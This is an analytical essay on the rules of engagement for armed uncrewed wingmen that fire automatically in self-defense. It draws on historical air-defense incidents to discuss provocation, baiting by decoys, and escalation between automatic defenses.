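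Suppose a commander sends an uncrewed wingman toward a missile battery, expecting its radar to lock on. If the wingman may fire at any radar that tracks it, the commander can get the battery destroyed without ordering an attack on it. In a war, such tactics are ordinary, and the law of war treats defensive and offensive shots alike as attacks. The problem arises in peacetime or a crisis, when a government must justify shooting as self-defense.

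The best example involving crewed aircraft comes from March 1986, when three American aircraft carriers took part in an announced exercise in the Gulf of Sidra. Libya claimed waters there that the United States considered international. On 24 March, American ships entered the claimed waters with armed aircraft overhead. Libya fired at least six missiles at the aircraft and hit nothing. American aircraft then fired HARMs at the missile site and sank a Libyan patrol boat near Misratah. The account in *Joint Pub 3-01.4* does not mention that boat firing at anyone.

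The United States had a strong reply to the charge of provocation. If the waters were international, its ships had a right to be there, and exercising that right did not make it lawful for the other side to fire missiles. But the aircraft carried HARMs and anti-ship missiles from the start, so their commanders had clearly prepared for this outcome.

American pilots' responses to Iraqi air defenses expanded over several years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Attacks North Iraq Missile Site* (1993), American aircraft fired at a missile site in January 1993 after its radar tracked two of them, and Iraq called the claim of radar tracking fabricated. For a time, American patrols ignored missile sites that did not challenge them. That changed after a bombing campaign in December 1998, when Iraq began attacking the patrols more often and President Clinton expanded the pilots' authority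 to respond.

The White House called the shot at the Roland radar "legitimate self-defense", although nobody had fired at the F-16, RFE/RL (1999) reported. Five days later, an F-16 fired a HARM at an early-warning radar, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Firm Against Increased Iraqi No-Fly Violations*. Early-warning radars search for aircraft at long range, and a different radar normally guides missiles, so this target was less closely connected to an immediate attack.

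By November 1999, the northern patrols alone had used more than 1,000 weapons against more than 240 targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Northern Watch*. They had destroyed guns and missile radars, but also communications and relay sites. The Congressional Research Service (2001) reports that in February 2001, allied aircraft struck five air-defense installations north of the southern no-fly zone in response to growing Iraqi challenges.

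Iraqi behavior explains part of this expansion. In those 11 months, the northern patrols counted 95 days on which Iraq fired and they responded. Still, in eight years the accepted response had grown from firing at a radar that tracked an aircraft to bombing installations outside the patrolled zone. Officials presented both as answers to Iraqi threats.

Defenders of armed wingmen can fairly reply that crewed aircraft have long flown where the enemy was likely to shoot, and then shot back. The American Wild Weasels did this deliberately over North Vietnam, drawing out missile sites in order to attack them. If that was acceptable, removing the pilot does not make it unlawful or dishonest.

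The reply refutes the claim that uncrewed aircraft created the problem, but it is a weaker defense of automatic fire. Wild Weasel crews took great risks. The first aircraft lost was shot down on 20 December 1965, less than a month after the unit reached Thailand. One crewman was captured and the other went missing. The prospect of such losses gives commanders a reason not to order these missions lightly. An uncrewed wingman costs roughly $28 million, but it has no crew to be killed or captured, so the same mission becomes easier to order.

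Crews could also exercise restraint in ways that a fixed setting doesn't allow. The patrols over Iraq ignored some missile sites for years, then began attacking them when the political situation changed. A wingman would need new instructions each time the situation changed, and it might still be using an old setting when a government wants calm.

The Department of Defense's 2023 exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles does not exclude a vehicle that its commander sent to draw fire. One test for separating defense from attack is whether the commander would still fly the mission if the enemy were certain to hold fire. A surveillance flight passes, but a flight meant mainly to make radars switch on so that a wingman can destroy them fails and should require approval as an attack. A commander's purpose would be hard to prove afterward, so limiting the weapon is safer. For example,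 a wingman entering defended airspace during a crisis could still fire its interceptors automatically, while a person decides every shot at a radar or aircraft.

### Baiting an automatic defense

An enemy can exploit any automatic response that it understands. The cheapest way is to exhaust the wingman's weapons with decoys. If the wingman fires two $150,000 interceptors at a $20,000 decoy that resembles a missile, the defender spends 15 times as much as the attacker. A wingman carrying four interceptors would use them all on two decoys.

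An enemy could also bait a wingman for political purposes, by placing a transmitter that imitates a missile radar beside a hospital and switching it on as the aircraft passes. Kopp lists resistance to dummy transmitters among the qualities an anti-radiation missile needs, so designers have long expected them. Parsch writes that during the Kosovo war, radars placed near schools and hospitals often prevented the use of HARM, because a missile that lost the signal might hit the wrong building. People decided that the risk was too high. An automatic response would need a current map of such buildings in its software.

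Human crews can also be baited. In 1982, Israel flew drones over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley to make Syrian missile crews switch on their radars, then destroyed most of the batteries. Kopp gives much of the credit to massed anti-radiation missiles. A crew that has been fooled once can become suspicious, but the same trick can work again on unchanged software. An enemy could also test the wingman safely by switching on a radar for a few seconds at different distances and recording when the aircraft reacts.

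### When two defenses react to each other

On 24 March 2003, an American Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf in Iraq, and the pilot fired a HARM that damaged the radar, US Central Command said in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot may have thought the radar was Iraqi and "did the right thing".

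Patriot batteries were there to stop missiles, and American pilots had long had permission to fire at a radar that locked on to them. Both rules were reasonable, but together they led Americans to attack each other, which neither side intended.

The exchange stopped after one shot, but it could have continued. Patriot batteries may defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, so the battery could have fired at the HARM, and the pilot might have thought it was attacking the F-16. If two automatic defenses each take two seconds to respond to the other's latest launch, five more launches follow the first within ten seconds, compared with two if people take five seconds over each response. At the end of those ten seconds, an operator supervising the automatic exchange would still be trying to understand how it began.

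The military later barred Patriot crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The ban prevents one side of such a loop from running by itself, but enemies cannot rely on each other to adopt the same restriction.

There is little public research on wingmen that fire in self-defense, but wargames have covered related situations. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at the think tank RAND, describes a game set in a future Asian crisis in which both sides had many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to signal resolve, which would make an accident more likely when tension was highest. One game cannot show how often this would happen, since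 different players might have been more cautious.

*Wargame of Drones* (2022), by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, found that security professionals in wargames tended to respond less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. The American decision not to strike Iran after losing the RQ-4 in 2019 fits this result. A government can more easily choose not to retaliate when nobody has died. A wingman that fires only at missiles preserves that possibility, because even if it fails, only a machine is lost. If it instead shoots down the enemy fighter, killing the pilot, the other government may respond as it would to the loss of any crewed aircraft.
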